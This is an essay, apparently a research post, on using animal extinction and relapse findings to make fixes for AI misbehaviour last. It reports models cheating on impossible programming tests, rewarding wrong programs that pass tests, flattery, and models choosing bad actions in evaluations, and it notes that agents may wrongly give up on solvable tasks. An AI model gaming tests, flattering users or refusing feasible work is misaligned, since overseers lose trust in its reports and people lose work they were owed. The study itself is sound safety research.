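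*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) turned existing programming tasks into impossible ones in this way and counted every pass as cheating. In the harder set, which contained tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks and o3 on 49%. When the models were told they could stop and flag the task for a human, the rates fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

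Flagging a task ended the attempt immediately, so it also removed later chances to cheat. That probably isn't the main reason for the drop in cheating, since allowing several submissions had raised cheating only from 33% to 38% on average across the models.

The option resembles functional communication training, such as teaching a child who hits to escape a task to ask for a break instead. But Zhong and colleagues changed only the instructions, not the models' weights, so their results show how the models behave when the option is available. To test whether the effect lasts, researchers could remove the option or leave the flag unanswered, then check whether cheating rises above its original level.

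### Keep rewarding the replacement

The animal experiments suggest four ways to make a replacement last in AI training, and the simplest is to keep rewarding it. Old responses mostly stayed infrequent in animals whose replacement response kept earning food. A model with fixed weights doesn't need continued reward, so the nearest equivalent is to include examples of the replacement in every later round of training.

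The evidence for this is indirect. When Razin and colleagues added a term to DPO that made the model imitate the preferred answers, its refusal rate no longer dropped. In the mathematics experiments, a weak reward was enough to keep long training on penalties from making the model worse. Short refreshers might be enough, because the models in Huang's experiments relearned a lost behavior faster than they had first learned it.

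Reinforcement learning could be a poor way to keep rewarding a replacement behavior if it scores each answer by comparing its reward with the group's average. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a prompt, all of them polite without flattery, and each earns a reward of 1. The average is also 1, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that flatters 1% of the time would produce no flattery in about 85% of such groups, so most of the training would have no effect. A rat still gets a pellet for a response it has mastered, whereas this kind of training does little to reinforce the replacement until the fault starts to return. Training the model to imitate good examples avoids this problem because it keeps pushing the model toward them.

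### Vary the training

Extinguished behavior often returns when an animal moves to a different box, which is a reason to train in more than one setting. A developer can vary the topic, the length of the conversation and the way users phrase their requests. Without that variation, a model's refusal can depend on wording that has nothing to do with the danger, as o3's did with the two pyrotechnics requests.

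In Huang's experiments, refusals lasted longer when the training answers were more varied. But the answers varied in what the model said, not in the situations it faced, so this isn't a direct test of the idea. Tice and colleagues came somewhat closer by using invented stories about well-behaved AI systems. The stories covered thousands of situations, and the benefit extended to questions with no matching stories. Nobody compared them with the same number of stories about a few situations, though.

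The main reason for doubt is that conversations can vary in far more ways than a rat's test chamber. An experimenter can change the chamber's walls, floor and smell, which make up much of what a rat is likely to notice. But a developer can't list everything in a prompt that might affect a language model's behavior, including signs that the prompt is artificial. A model could therefore behave well in ten thousand invented situations and still behave differently in real ones.

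### Practice without reward

Rats that had practiced while neither lever produced food did not return to the old lever when the food stopped for good. Copying this literally, by withholding reward from every answer, would teach most language models nothing, as the earlier calculation showed. Penalizing every answer instead could do harm. In Xu's experiments, penalties worked better when the method skipped problems on which every answer had failed and used weaker penalties on problems where few had passed. When every answer has failed, penalties discourage those answers but don't steer the model toward a better one.

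The rats could also notice that the food was missing, whereas a model normally can't see its reward. This is the strongest reason to think the method won't transfer, and it suggests a version in which the model can see the failure. An agent could practice on tasks where its approved tool returns error messages. It would earn a reward only for clearly reporting the problem, not for using that tool or going back to a forbidden one. Impossible programming tasks could provide similar practice, although Zhong and colleagues used them only for testing.

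The agent would then have learned another replacement, which could fail too if nobody answered its reports. It might also start giving up on tasks that are hard but possible. A developer would need to mix in plenty of solvable tasks and check how often the agent reported those.

### Limit the reward for the fault

The momentum model predicts that an old response will return less if it was rewarded less in the past, although in children, rewarding it less before treatment did little to reduce its return, measured in responses per minute. Applying this prediction to AI training would mean not accidentally rewarding the fault during reinforcement learning, and perhaps showing the model fewer examples of it in pretraining.

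Accidental reward is common. On TACO, another set of programming problems, 64.5% of Qwen3-4B's programs that passed the available tests were wrong, and ordinary training would have rewarded them all. Xu's method avoids this by never rewarding a pass. This is probably the easiest of the four ideas to defend, because rewarding wrong answers is undesirable whether or not they would come back later.

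The evidence on pretraining is mixed. When Tice and colleagues removed the documents that discussed AI systems, about 9% of the total, the model chose the bad action 31% of the time instead of 45%. Keeping those documents and adding the stories about well-behaved systems worked better. Adding the stories only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

Tice and colleagues got a contrary result from another model, whose pretraining included extra stories about AI systems behaving badly. At first it chose the bad action more often than the ordinary model, 51% of the time compared with 45%, but after both had gone through the same fine-tuning, it did so less often. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a fault may make it easier for later training to target. They trained each kind of model only once, so the difference could be due to chance. If the result holds up,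 removing every example of a fault from pretraining could make the fault harder to train away later.
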